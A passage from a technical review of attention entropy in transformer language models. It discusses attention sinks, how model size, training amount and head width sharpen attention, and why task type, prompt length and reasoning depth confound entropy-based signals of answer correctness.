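Differences between model sizes may partly reflect differences in training. The 7B and 13B LLaMA models that Gao and colleagues used were trained on about 1 trillion tokens, and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, but that is roughly 730 tokens per parameter for the 410M model and 25 for the 12B model, so the smaller model had far more training relative to its size.

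Gu and colleagues studied such effects by training small models of about 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps and disappeared when there was too little data. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, which shrinks a model's parameters more strongly during training, increased the share of sink heads from 18% to 41%.

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens in total for each model. Attention sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and much more common with longer texts, although the models predicted text about equally well. Gu and colleagues found that their sink measure tends to fall as the test texts get longer.

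A model family's training format can matter more than its size. In another experiment with 120M models, Barbero and colleagues varied how they packed documents into training sequences and whether a start marker always came first. The share of sink heads ranged from 28% to 91% between models with nearly the same prediction loss (2.67 and 2.69). That range is about twice the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, but the figures are only loosely comparable because this experiment used a lower threshold, 0.3, for counting sink heads. The test format also has to match the training format. When they left out the start marker for a model trained with it always first, the share fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose to 7.56.

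Attention design also differs between families. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared two versions of Pythia-2.8B, one with a gate that can directly scale down the output of attention. The gated version gave about 13 times less attention to the first token, and a 410M pair differed in the same direction. Training data can also shift entropy. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), a GPT-2 model trained on text with its tokens shuffled had much higher normalised entropy than models of the same size trained on the same text forwards or backwards.

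Post-training can also affect attention more than a change in size does. In Gu and colleagues' data, 88.34% of heads were sink heads in the chat version of Mistral-7B and 97.49% in the base version, a difference of about nine percentage points. LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B differed by less than one percentage point.

### Moving a threshold to another size

A threshold on average entropy can fail even if the working heads behave identically at two model sizes. Suppose that, in the earlier example with idle heads at 1.02 nats and working heads at 3 nats, the working heads rise to 3.3 nats when the answer is wrong.

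| Share of idle heads | Right answers (nats) | Wrong answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (smaller model) | 2.09 | 2.25 |
| 78% (larger model) | 1.46 | 1.52 |

An entropy threshold of 2.17 nats perfectly separates right from wrong answers in the smaller model but misses every wrong answer in the larger one. The entropy gap between right and wrong answers is also smaller in the larger model, at 0.07 nats compared with 0.16, so random variation would cause more misclassifications even with a new threshold.

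Removing the first token would fix this example, but in real models secondary sinks, head dimension and training format can also change the average. Normalised entropy only corrects for the number of visible tokens. The ranking of answers may be more stable across model sizes, as it was for the three sizes of Qwen3 that Ostmeier and colleagues tested, but a threshold chosen for an 8B model can't be reused for a 70B model from the same family.

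## Why attention sharpens with training and size

A head's attention sharpens when its logits move further apart. More training, wider heads and deeper networks could each cause this, and larger models often have all three.

### How larger logits lower entropy

Suppose we multiply all of a head's logits by a positive number $b$. The weights become $a_j=e^{bs_j}/\sum_m e^{bs_m}$, and their entropy is

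$$H=\ln\Bigl(\sum_j e^{bs_j}\Bigr)-b\sum_j a_js_j$$

The derivative of the first term is the average logit under the attention weights. The derivative of the second term cancels that average and leaves one more piece:

$$\frac{dH}{db}=-b\,\mathrm{Var}_a(s),\qquad \mathrm{Var}_a(s)=\sum_j a_js_j^2-\Bigl(\sum_j a_js_j\Bigr)^2$$

A variance is never negative, so scaling the logits up lowers the entropy unless the logits are all equal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves the same result in terms of the temperature $\tau=1/b$, with entropy rising with temperature at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_a(s)/\tau^3$.

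Softmax turns attention logits of 2, 1 and 0 into weights with an entropy of 0.83 nats, and the variance of the logits under those weights is 0.42. Doubling the logits lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats. Adding 5 to each logit would leave the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Scaling up the logits never changes which token has the highest one, so if that token is the wrong choice, it gets even more weight. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proposes adjusting the temperature to the entropy while the model runs. It warns against lowering the temperature to zero, because the right token would get no weight whenever another token had a higher logit.

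For $n$ tokens whose logits follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the entropy is about $\ln n-s^2/2$, the approximation used earlier for long texts. The second column of the table shows this approximation for 1,000 tokens, and the third shows an estimate of the true average entropy over random draws of the logits.

| Standard deviation $s$ | $\ln n-s^2/2$ (nats) | Average over draws (nats) | Effective positions |
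|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.41 | 6.41 | about 610 |
| 2 | 4.91 | about 5.0 | about 150 |
| 3 | 2.41 | about 3.3 | about 27 |

The approximation is already poor at $s=3$. It assumes that most of the weight goes to tokens with scores around three standard deviations above the mean, but 1,000 tokens include only one or two that high. The formula reaches zero at $s=\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or 3.72 here, which is the cutoff that Liu and colleagues used to define concentrated attention.

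Logits that are large enough for one text length may be too small for another. If a head's highest logit exceeds its lowest by at most $\Delta$, no token can have a weight above

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

If a head's highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most $\Delta=10$ before the softmax, the largest weight it can put on one token is 0.96 in a text of 1,000 tokens, 0.18 at 100,000 and 0.02 at a million. The entropy is at least the negative logarithm of the largest weight, so with $\Delta$ fixed it grows without bound as the text gets longer. To keep a weight of 0.9 on one token while all the others tie, a head needs a score gap of 9.1 at 1,000 tokens and 13.7 at 100,000.

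Barbero and colleagues explain that tokenisation limits how far apart a trained model's logits can be. As *Softmax is not Enough* proves, this means that attention over the whole text can't stay sharp at every length. A model that has to pick out single tokens in long texts therefore has to develop large logits during training.

### Training and the one-third law

Liu and colleagues propose a law for how fast training enlarges the logits. Suppose a head already ranks the tokens correctly, and its only remaining error is that its attention is not sharp enough. Let $\beta$ be the standard deviation of its logits.

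When $\beta$ is large, the top token gets nearly all the weight on most inputs. Errors remain where the two highest logits almost tie, with a gap smaller than about $1/\beta$ standard deviations. If near-ties occur at some steady rate in the data, the share of such inputs is proportional to $1/\beta$, and so is the loss that they cause. Gradient descent then enlarges the logits at a rate proportional to the slope of that loss:

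$$L\approx\frac{c}{\beta},\qquad \frac{d\beta}{d\tau}\propto\frac{1}{\beta^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\propto\tau^{1/3}\quad\text{and}\quad L\propto\tau^{-1/3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, which measures how much training the model has had. Eight times as much training doubles the logits and halves this part of the loss. The logits grow slowly because a sharper head has fewer near-ties left to learn from.

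Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. After they subtracted the loss that no amount of training would remove, the loss curves for eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, fell on one line with a slope close to −1/3. In the 12B model, the logits of the low-entropy heads grew at roughly the predicted rate late in training, while the logits for the next token levelled off. High-entropy heads grew more slowly or stopped. For the attention logits, they compared the data by eye with a line of slope 1/3 and did not fit an exponent.

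They also trained a small Pythia model to copy another model's next-token logits directly, which removes the output softmax from training. Some attention logits still grew at about the same rate, so the output softmax can't be the only cause of the slow improvement.

The evidence from OLMo-2, another open model family, is weaker. Its loss exponents were close to one third (0.35, 0.30 and 0.36 for the 1B, 7B and 13B models). But the later heads of the 13B model were at most slightly below the cutoff for concentrated attention, and the head that Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate logit growth is in layer 1. They suggest that the difference may arise because OLMo-2 normalises queries and keys before comparing them.

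The law concerns the amount of training, and Liu and colleagues did not explore the effect of model size. The law could still explain part of the difference between sizes when larger models train for longer. The two largest LLaMA models that Gao and colleagues studied were trained on 1.4 times as many tokens as the smaller ones, which would make the logits of their sharp heads about 12% larger if nothing else differed. The learning rate often differs too. In Pythia it varies with model size, so models trained on the same number of tokens can have different values of $\tau$.

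Width may also affect how fast query and key matrices grow. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) examined Adam, a common training method that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. They found that an idealised Adam step for a square matrix with $w$ rows can stretch a vector by a factor of at least $0.71\sqrt{w}$ times the learning rate, if random noise and the true gradient are equally large. That is 23 times the learning rate for 1,024 rows and 45 times for 4,096. Query and key matrices can therefore grow faster in a wider model, unless its developers lower the learning rate to compensate.

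### Wider heads and the first token

Larger logits can sharpen attention on any token, but much of the sharpness in trained models comes from attention sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models from scratch to find out which design choices produce sinks. They started from a 7-billion-parameter design and trained each model on 100 billion tokens unless the experiment varied that number.

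The table shows how head dimension affects perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. In one series, every layer had 32 heads, so narrower heads also reduced total attention capacity. In the other, Sun and colleagues added heads as they narrowed them, to keep their combined dimension at 4,096 per layer.

| Head dimension | Sink heads (32 heads) | Perplexity | Sink heads (fixed total) | Perplexity |
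|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 |

Sun and colleagues explain this by how a head distinguishes the first token from the others. The first token can attend only to itself, so each layer's attention step transforms it the same way in every text. One or two early feed-forward networks then give its vector a few enormous entries. In Qwen3-8B, this happened for 99.93% of the tokens in the vocabulary when they were placed first. The normalisation step before each attention layer divides the vector by its length, which shrinks the other entries to almost nothing and leaves the large ones in nearly fixed proportions.

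As a result, the first token has almost the same key whatever the word is. A head can learn queries that lie close to this key and far from the others, and a longer key vector makes it easier to separate this key from the rest. The enormous entries help but aren't essential. When Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation step after each block, the largest entry fell from 3,818 to 520, but 44.7% of the heads were still sinks.

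Head dimension stays the same across the Llama 3.1 models, so it can't explain the trend there, but it could contribute in Pythia, where head dimension doubles from 64 to 128. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, that doubling raised the share by 8 percentage points with 32 heads, but by only 2 when the total dimension across heads was fixed. Increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32, each with 128 dimensions, raised the share from 37.1% to 46.0%.

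More training had a larger effect than either. Doubling training from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens raised the share of sink heads from 46.0% to 63.3% and lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5. Anyone comparing models of different sizes could easily mistake this effect for one of size if the models had different amounts of training.

### Depth and idle heads

Barbero and colleagues suggest that larger models might need more sinks to limit what they call over-mixing. Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens, and if every layer mixes them a little, the vectors become more and more alike. In a deep model, they would end up too similar to distinguish one token from another.

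A simple calculation shows why depth matters. Suppose each layer moves every token's vector 5% of the way towards the average of all tokens, so the differences between tokens shrink by 5% per layer. After 32 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, 19% of the difference is left. After 126 layers, the depth of the 405B model, only 0.16% is left. To keep 19% after 126 layers, each layer could move the vectors only 1.3% of the way towards the average. Real models also have feed-forward networks and other computations that can push tokens apart again, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

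An attention head mixes less information between tokens when its output is close to zero, but the softmax makes this difficult. The attention weights must add up to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight when none is relevant. It can instead put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

Barbero and colleagues found a clear example in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Of the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start marker has the smallest. So the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise, although its attention entropy is low in both cases.

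Results with gates, which can shrink a head's output directly, support this account. When Sun and colleagues computed a gate for each head from the current token's vector, the share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 6.4% with no change in perplexity. Gates that stayed the same for every input left the share above 41%. Heads seem to use sinks to switch themselves off, and largely stop doing so when a gate that responds to the current token can do it instead. But switching a head off can be useful for many reasons, so these results don't show that over-mixing is the cause.

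Barbero and colleagues tested for over-mixing directly by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread to other tokens in Gemma 7B. It spread much more when they removed the start marker. That fits their account, but removing the marker can also damage the model in other ways. In their own small models, removing it sharply increased the loss.

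Barbero and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how strongly one token can influence another. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each route through the layers, then adds up the products. A sink lowers the weights on ordinary tokens, which lowers these products. More layers, more heads and longer texts all add routes, which is why Barbero and colleagues expect more sinks in large models and in models trained on long texts. But an upper bound can rise without the actual influence rising, so the prediction has to be tested separately.

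The Llama 3.1 results agree with the prediction about size, but they can't isolate the effect of depth, and no experiment by Barbero and colleagues varies depth alone. A better test would train models with 16, 32 and 64 layers, all with the same width and training data.

The evidence conflicts on whether training on longer texts produces more attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in small models trained on longer texts. Sun and colleagues varied which positions counted towards the training loss. The share of sink heads was 42.1% when the loss covered positions 1 to 256 and 46.0% when it covered positions 1 to 4,096, so the maximum length mattered little. But the share fell to 13.0% when they excluded the first 1,024 positions from the loss, and to 1.2% when they excluded the first 2,048.

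Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by drawing attention away from distant ones. If sinks mainly protected against over-mixing in long texts, they should have survived in models trained only on later positions. However, the researchers measured sinks on sentences from C4, a collection of web text. If many of these sentences were shorter than 1,024 tokens, the models trained only on later positions were tested at positions where they had never learned to predict.

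### Do gradients suppress diffuse attention?

Attention may also sharpen because training changes diffuse patterns more than sharp ones, a hypothesis mentioned earlier. In *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, Ostmeier and colleagues use this hypothesis to connect entropy with correctness. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical argument, which they present as motivation and not as a formal guarantee.

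The argument uses the softmax Jacobian, a table of how fast each attention weight changes with each logit. Its entries are

$$J_{ij}=\begin{cases}a_i(1-a_i)&\text{if } i=j\\-a_ia_j&\text{if } i\neq j\end{cases}$$

The paper states that the size of this table rises steadily with order-2 Rényi entropy. Its appendix derives the entries correctly and then states, without further steps, that their Schatten-2 norm is exactly that entropy. The Schatten-2 norm, also known as the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Working out that sum gives

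$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2=\sum_i a_i^2-2\sum_i a_i^3+\Bigl(\sum_i a_i^2\Bigr)^2$$

For attention spread evenly over $n$ tokens, this is $(n-1)/n^2$. The table compares it with the sum of the diagonal entries alone.

| Attention pattern | Order-2 entropy (nats) | Squared norm $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ | Diagonal sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even over 2 tokens | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
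| Even over 10 tokens | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Even over 1,000 tokens | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The norm rises as attention spreads from one token to two, then falls almost to zero as attention spreads further, so it doesn't always rise with entropy. By this measure, attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens is far more stable than attention split evenly between two.

The diagonal sum equals $1-\sum_i a_i^2$, so it does rise with order-2 entropy. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* uses this sum, the total sensitivity, as the input to its correctness score, so changing the norm corrects the formula.

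It doesn't repair the rest of the argument. The Jacobian measures how easily the weights change but not in which direction training will change them. Let $g_j$ be the rate at which the loss rises when token $j$ gets more weight. The gradient for that token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=a_j\Bigl(g_j-\sum_m a_mg_m\Bigr)$$

If two tokens are equally useful, their values of $g$ are equal and the gradient is zero, so an even split of attention between them stays even, though the norm is large. A head that has to average twenty prices could keep its attention spread out for the same reason.

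Sharp attention can be stable even when it is wrong. Suppose a head gives 0.999 of its weight to the wrong token and 0.001 to the right one. Because the attention is so sharp, the gradient that would correct it is 250 times smaller than for an even split between the same two tokens, which makes the head hard to correct through training.

Separately from this derivation, Ostmeier and colleagues tracked attention entropy in the heads of OLMo-2-1B across its released training checkpoints. They report that the entropy curve, which they plot with the model's TriviaQA accuracy, confirms the downward pressure they expected. The one-third law and growing sinks would also lower entropy, so the curve supports the claim that attention sharpens during training but does not identify the cause. A closer test would be to check whether the heads with the most sensitive attention at one checkpoint lose the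 most entropy by the next.

### Entropy collapse

Attention can become so sharp that it disrupts training. Zhai and colleagues call this entropy collapse. They tracked the average attention entropy of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that attends over patches of a picture. Brief swings in its training loss coincided with sharp dips in entropy. When they doubled the learning rate, attention entropy fell to nearly zero in every layer and training failed. They also saw collapse and instability together in translation and speech recognition.

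Researchers tested whether sharp attention contributes to training failure by suddenly multiplying all attention logits by ten. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the change. The timing fits their explanation that the early change made the loss surface too steeply curved for the size of the training steps. However, multiplying the logits also changes the gradients directly, so the experiment doesn't show that low entropy caused all the damage.

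Zhai and colleagues also proved that attention entropy has a minimum that depends on the size of the logits. If a position's vector of logits has length at most $\sigma$, the lowest possible entropy over 1,000 tokens is 6.40 nats for $\sigma=5$, 0.48 for $\sigma=10$ and 0.005 for $\sigma=15$. So a moderate increase in the weights can allow entropy to collapse almost to zero.

Their remedy rescales each weight matrix so that a single learned number controls how much the matrix can stretch a vector. On an image classification task, the standard method failed with seven of eight combinations of training settings. The remedy worked with all eight, and its accuracy averaged 81.4%.

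In *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, Hong and Lee (2025) attribute attention entropy collapse to the softmax's sensitivity to the variance of its logits. They find that attention methods that control this variance, or are less sensitive to it, prevent collapse in language models and in a small attention-only model. They also find that concentrated attention increases the norm of the attention-weight matrix, which makes gradients explode. For example, if 1,000 positions all attend only to the same token, the matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, compared with a factor of 1 if they all attend evenly to every token.

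Sharp attention can cause both tiny and exploding gradients. The gradients for the head's own logits become tiny because changing those logits hardly changes the attention weights any more. Gradients can explode when every position attends to the same token, because the gradients from all those positions pass through the values and add up at that token.

Low entropy doesn't always indicate trouble. Sink heads also have low entropy, and large, successful models have many of them. Sun and colleagues found that badly chosen learning rates reduced the share of sink heads, and they describe this share as a rough indicator of healthy training. But in their own results, a higher share sometimes came with worse perplexity. Keeping the learning rate high to the end raised the share from 46.0% to 56.8% and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. A model with attention layers in place of its feed-forward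 networks had 73.9% sink heads and a perplexity of 10.8.

The clearest case of attention sharpening while performance worsens as models grow comes from reinforcement learning. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to estimate how much future reward an action would bring in simulated robot tasks. As the models grew from 0.4 to 26 million parameters, their attention entropy fell substantially, and in one set of tasks the average success rate dropped from 46% to 6%. The largest model attended mostly to a handful of its inputs, and its estimates varied erratically between similar actions. The number of inputs, which sets the maximum possible entropy, was the same at every size, so it can't explain the fall in entropy.

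Dong and colleagues then added a training term that steers each layer's entropy towards a chosen target. With this term and a small change to how the model labels its inputs, performance improved by 43% from the smallest model to the largest, averaged over 25 tasks. Removing only the entropy term from the largest model substantially lowered its performance. Rewarding high entropy at a fixed rate, with no target, worked better than leaving entropy uncontrolled but significantly worse than steering it towards a target.

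## How task type shifts the baseline

A model's usual attention entropy depends on the task. An entropy that is high for arithmetic may be normal for summarization, so a threshold tuned on arithmetic could reject good summaries. The size of this shift is hard to measure because tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with how the model solves them, most importantly in prompt length.

### A ranking that follows prompt length

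Moghadasi and Ghaderi's ranking, discussed earlier, placed mathematics first of twelve kinds of task, code third and scientific explanation last. Their formula favours long prompts, and they gave each model only two prompts per category.

The prompts listed in the paper average 8.5 words for mathematics, 6.5 for code and 3 for scientific explanation, the same order as their reported entropy. Across eleven categories (excluding logic puzzles, whose prompts the paper abbreviates), word count and reported entropy have a correlation of 0.86, or 0.69 without mathematics. Prompt length probably contributes a lot to the reported entropy, but the exact amount is unclear because words are a crude substitute for tokens and the reported scores are too high for prompts this short.

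All six models scored highest on mathematics, but they were given the same prompts, so any effect of prompt length would also appear in all six. Different prompts could easily reverse the ranking. For example, with uniform attention in a causal model, a six-token addition problem would score 6.6 on the paper's formula, and a fourteen-token request to explain photosynthesis would score 25.2.

### What differs between tasks

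Prompt length varies widely between standard benchmarks. Among the eleven that Chen and colleagues used, prompts averaged 78 tokens for GSM8K, 165 for HumanEval (a set of Python programming problems) and 3,287 for HotpotQA. The maximum attention entropy at the end of prompts of these lengths is 4.36, 5.11 and 8.10 nats, respectively.

Tasks also differ in how many parts of the input the model needs to use. It may need only one sentence to answer a question about a date, but it must compare twelve monthly figures to find the year's best month for sales.

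A task's average attention entropy also depends on its mix of tokens. Suppose tokens that depend on distant text have an entropy of 4 nats and all others have 1.5. The average is then 1.63 nats if 5% of the tokens depend on distant text and 2.5 if 40% do, even though each kind of token has the same entropy in both cases.

In *Learning When to Attend*, Choudhary, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) found that tasks differ in how often tokens need to attend to the whole text. They modified three Qwen models so that each token first attends to a local window of about 4,000 tokens. A small learned switch then determines, at each layer, whether the token also needs to attend to the whole text. On average, about 80% of tokens skipped this second step. Tokens skipped it most often when the model had to recall one item from a long text, less often when it had to rank passages by relevance, and least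 often in in-context learning, where the model infers a task from examples in the prompt and has to compare them repeatedly.

The switch measures how often tokens depend on distant text, but not how widely they spread their attention when they do. Still, the result means that an average over a whole answer can hide the relevant tokens, because in a recall task the few tokens that attend to distant text contribute little to the average.

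Answer length also affects average entropy. Later tokens in a long answer have more text to attend to, and averages over short answers are noisier. If the entropies of single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 nat, their average has a standard deviation of 0.35 over 8 tokens and 0.07 over 200. Neighbouring tokens are probably not independent, which would make the second figure larger, but averages for short trivia answers should still vary more than those for long summaries.

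Part of the baseline depends on the model and stays the same across tasks. In the three small models that Chen and colleagues examined, normalised entropy followed the same course through the layers on all eleven tasks. It fell sharply in the first layers, rose and declined gradually in the middle, then rose again before a final drop. In Qwen3-0.6B, four heads stayed above 0.5 on every task and three stayed below 0.06. An average that includes such heads will understate how much entropy in the other heads varies with the task.

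### Evidence in one place or many

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) provides the clearest measurements of the task effect. It reports the attention entropy of Llama-3-8B on tasks from RULER, a benchmark of long, mostly artificial texts. The entropies are averages over the first ten generated tokens of fifty samples per category. RULER builds every task to a set length, so prompt length is unlikely to explain the differences between tasks.

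The last column of the table shows the share of tokens the model needed to reach 95% of its normal performance. It comes from a separate test in which each attention step could use only the tokens with the highest attention logits. The effective positions are calculated assuming the entropies are in nats.

| Task | What the model must do | Attention entropy | Effective positions | Tokens needed |
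|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | Find one planted fact | 1.93 | 6.9 | 0.001% |
| Variable tracking | Follow a chain of assignments | 2.11 | 8.2 | 0.11% |
| Question answering | Answer from one or more passages | 2.27 | 9.7 | 0.23% |
| Multiple needles | Find planted facts among several | 2.33 | 10.3 | 0.27% |
| Word counting | Find the most frequent words | 2.68 | 14.6 | 8.87% |

The tasks rank in the same order by entropy as by the share of tokens needed. The correlation between the two columns is 0.85, though it depends heavily on word counting, which needs far more tokens than the other tasks.

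Entropy was higher on the multiple-needle task than on question answering, even though the model usually succeeded on the needle tasks and did worse on question answering. A detector that treated high entropy as a sign of error would therefore have rated the answers to the questions as more reliable than the retrieved needles, which were more often right.

The average also understates how different the tasks are. Word counting requires almost 9,000 times the share of tokens that finding a single needle does, but the effective number of positions only doubles. Many heads probably behave much the same on every task, so the few that attend to the word list have little effect on the average.

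Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *The Sparse Frontier* with other models and a wider range of tasks. They classified tasks by scope, which is how much information the answer needs, and dispersion, which is how hard that information is to locate. Then they restricted attention in Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with six methods. Performance on questions about a single passage hardly dropped when the models computed only a twentieth of the usual attention. On tasks with high scope or high dispersion, performance dropped with some methods even when the models computed a third to a half of the usual attention.

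In one high-scope task, a model reads a long story and lists the chapters in which nobody buys anything. No sentence in the story contains the answer, so the model has to check every chapter, and doing this properly involves broad attention.

How well a task tolerates restricted attention is only indirect evidence about entropy, because it also depends on how the method selects tokens. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, variable tracking needed only 0.11% of the tokens, but Nawrot and colleagues found that it was one of the tasks on which some methods did worse under modest restrictions. The method in the first study searches for the tokens with the highest logits for each new token. The methods in the second use coarser estimates of which tokens matter, and missing one link in the chain of assignments is enough to get the answer wrong.

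Changing the task affects different heads differently. *FlexPrefill* (Lai, Lu et al., 2025) measured how much of the attention map each head needs to cover a fixed share of its attention. The distribution over heads and layers changed with the type of task and the length of the text. Subtracting one number per task from every head's entropy would therefore overcorrect some heads and undercorrect others.

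### Harder sums

Difficulty can shift entropy even within one type of task. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B arithmetic problems at four levels of difficulty. They used a single domain and question format because attention entropy is sensitive to structure and content, which makes different kinds of question hard to compare. They also tested the problems with reasoning steps added.

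| Difficulty | Without reasoning steps | With reasoning steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4.442 | 4.439 | −0.003 |
| Level 2 | 4.796 | 4.726 | −0.070 |
| Level 3 | 5.043 | 4.937 | −0.106 |
| Level 4 | 6.101 | 5.920 | −0.181 |

Entropy rose at every level, and the reasoning steps lowered it more for harder problems. Shang and colleagues compare this to human working memory. In their view, a harder problem requires the model to process more pieces of information at once, and writing out the steps reduces that number.

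A small sum shows how this could work. To add 17, 25, 38 and 46 in one step, a head might have to attend equally to all four numbers, which gives an entropy of 1.39 nats. If the model first writes that 17 + 25 = 42, the next step needs only 42 and 38, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The text is longer, but each step draws on fewer parts of it. Longer texts usually raise entropy, so the fall in the table is more informative than a rise would have been. But the fall is small, at 3% for the hardest problems, and Shang and colleagues give no measure of how much individual problems vary.

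The rise with difficulty is much larger, but input length could explain it, depending on how lengths were matched. One passage describes matching input length across difficulty levels, and another describes matching it within each level. Only the first would rule out length as an explanation. If the entropies are in bits, the effective number of positions grows from about 22 at the easiest level to about 69 at the hardest. Diffuse attention would produce the same increase if the hardest problems were about three times as long as the easiest.

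It is also unclear whether the attention weights were averaged over heads before entropy was computed. If they were, the rise in entropy could come from heads attending to different tokens.

The experiment doesn't compare right and wrong answers to problems of the same difficulty, which matters because models make more mistakes on harder problems. If entropy rises with difficulty, it will be higher on average for wrong answers even if it doesn't indicate whether the model solved a particular problem. Entropy could then still help decide which questions to send to a better model, but it wouldn't measure confidence in an answer.

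### Long chains of reasoning

The same difficulty arises within a single answer when later steps are more error-prone than earlier ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested models on puzzles that require exact bookkeeping. In the main puzzle, a model must sort a scrambled list by swapping neighbouring items, writing out the list after every swap, and one wrong swap can ruin all the later steps.

In five open models, attention entropy had a correlation of −0.68 to −0.74 with accuracy at each step, so steps with more diffuse attention were more often wrong. Entropy accounted for about half of the variance in accuracy. In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was −0.42 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.74 in the last.

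These are among the strongest associations between attention entropy and errors in any study, but entropy and errors both change with depth, meaning the number of steps. Entropy rose over the course of an answer, and accuracy fell steeply as the puzzles got longer. Llama-3.1-8B solved 86.5% of puzzles that needed up to 10 steps and 6.4% of those that needed more than 40. If depth had a correlation of 0.85 with entropy and −0.85 with accuracy, entropy and accuracy would have a correlation of −0.72 even if neither affected the other. The paper acknowledges that shared dependence on depth explains part of its result, but cites the stronger correlation in later layers as indirect evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation. However, entropy in later layers might follow depth more closely.

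Much of the growth in entropy could come from the text getting longer, which raises the maximum possible entropy. Entropy grew faster than its maximum only after about 50 steps, and the longest puzzles needed 60, though models can take more steps than necessary. If the prompt has 150 tokens and each step adds 30, the maximum rises by 3.4 bits from step 1 to step 60. The measured slopes of 0.023 to 0.031 bits per step give a rise of only 1.4 to 1.8 bits, so entropy would have fallen as a share of its maximum.

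Late steps can also go wrong because of earlier mistakes. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. By the paper's calculation, rising entropy accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that its theory requires. The rest would have to come from declining attention to the important earlier tokens, which the paper did not measure separately.

Comparing right and wrong continuations at the same step number and after the same earlier steps would remove most of these problems. If wrong continuations still had higher entropy, the case for using entropy as a warning signal would be much stronger.

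The paper limits its claims to tasks in which a model must keep track of one exact state through a long sequence of operations. It doesn't predict the same result for summaries or for short word problems like those in GSM8K, so its negative correlation is weak evidence for the direction of the effect on other tasks.

### Code

Controlled comparisons of attention entropy in code and other text are hard to find. The closest is from Chen and colleagues, who used HumanEval coding prompts averaging 165 tokens and problems from the AIME mathematics competition averaging 160. Entropy followed the same pattern across layers on both. However, they plot entropy by layer and emphasise the shared shape, which doesn't settle whether code has a higher or lower average. They also measured entropy only at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code.

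*The Deterministic Horizon* includes a task where models track the values of variables through a running Python program. In three models, entropy and accuracy correlated at −0.70 to −0.73, almost the same as in the list-sorting puzzle. The two tasks could still have different baselines. Adding 2 bits to every entropy in the Python task would leave the correlation unchanged, but a threshold chosen on the puzzle would no longer work.

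*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) compares different versions of the same programs, which removes many differences in content. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had to predict the output of each program from its original version and from an obfuscated one, rewritten to be harder to read. With obfuscated code, the late layers gave substantially more attention to the code relative to the other tokens in the prompt. Success was associated with more attention to the code and with selective attention within it. This agrees with the idea that sharp attention helps, at least for this task, but the comparison is between programs and doesn't show how code differs from prose.

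The rest of the argument about code is inferred from how programs work. A closing bracket has one partner, so a head that matches brackets could have an entropy close to zero. But a variable name may have many earlier copies. If `total` has occurred six times and a head attends equally to all six copies, the head's entropy is 1.79 nats, even though the model may assign a probability close to 1 to `total` as the next word.

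In code completion, a literal such as a number or string may have no earlier copy in the context, which leaves attention heads that copy earlier tokens with nothing to copy. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), which classifies attention patterns in code completion, treats literals separately from variable and function names because the two pose different difficulties.

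When a head attends to a distant definition in code, its entropy depends on the length of the file, because the same lead in attention logits gives the definition a smaller share of attention in a longer file. If a head gives a function's definition a logit 8 higher than every other token's, its entropy is 0.29 nats in a file of 100 tokens and 4.71 nats in a file of 3,000, even though it picks out the right line in both.

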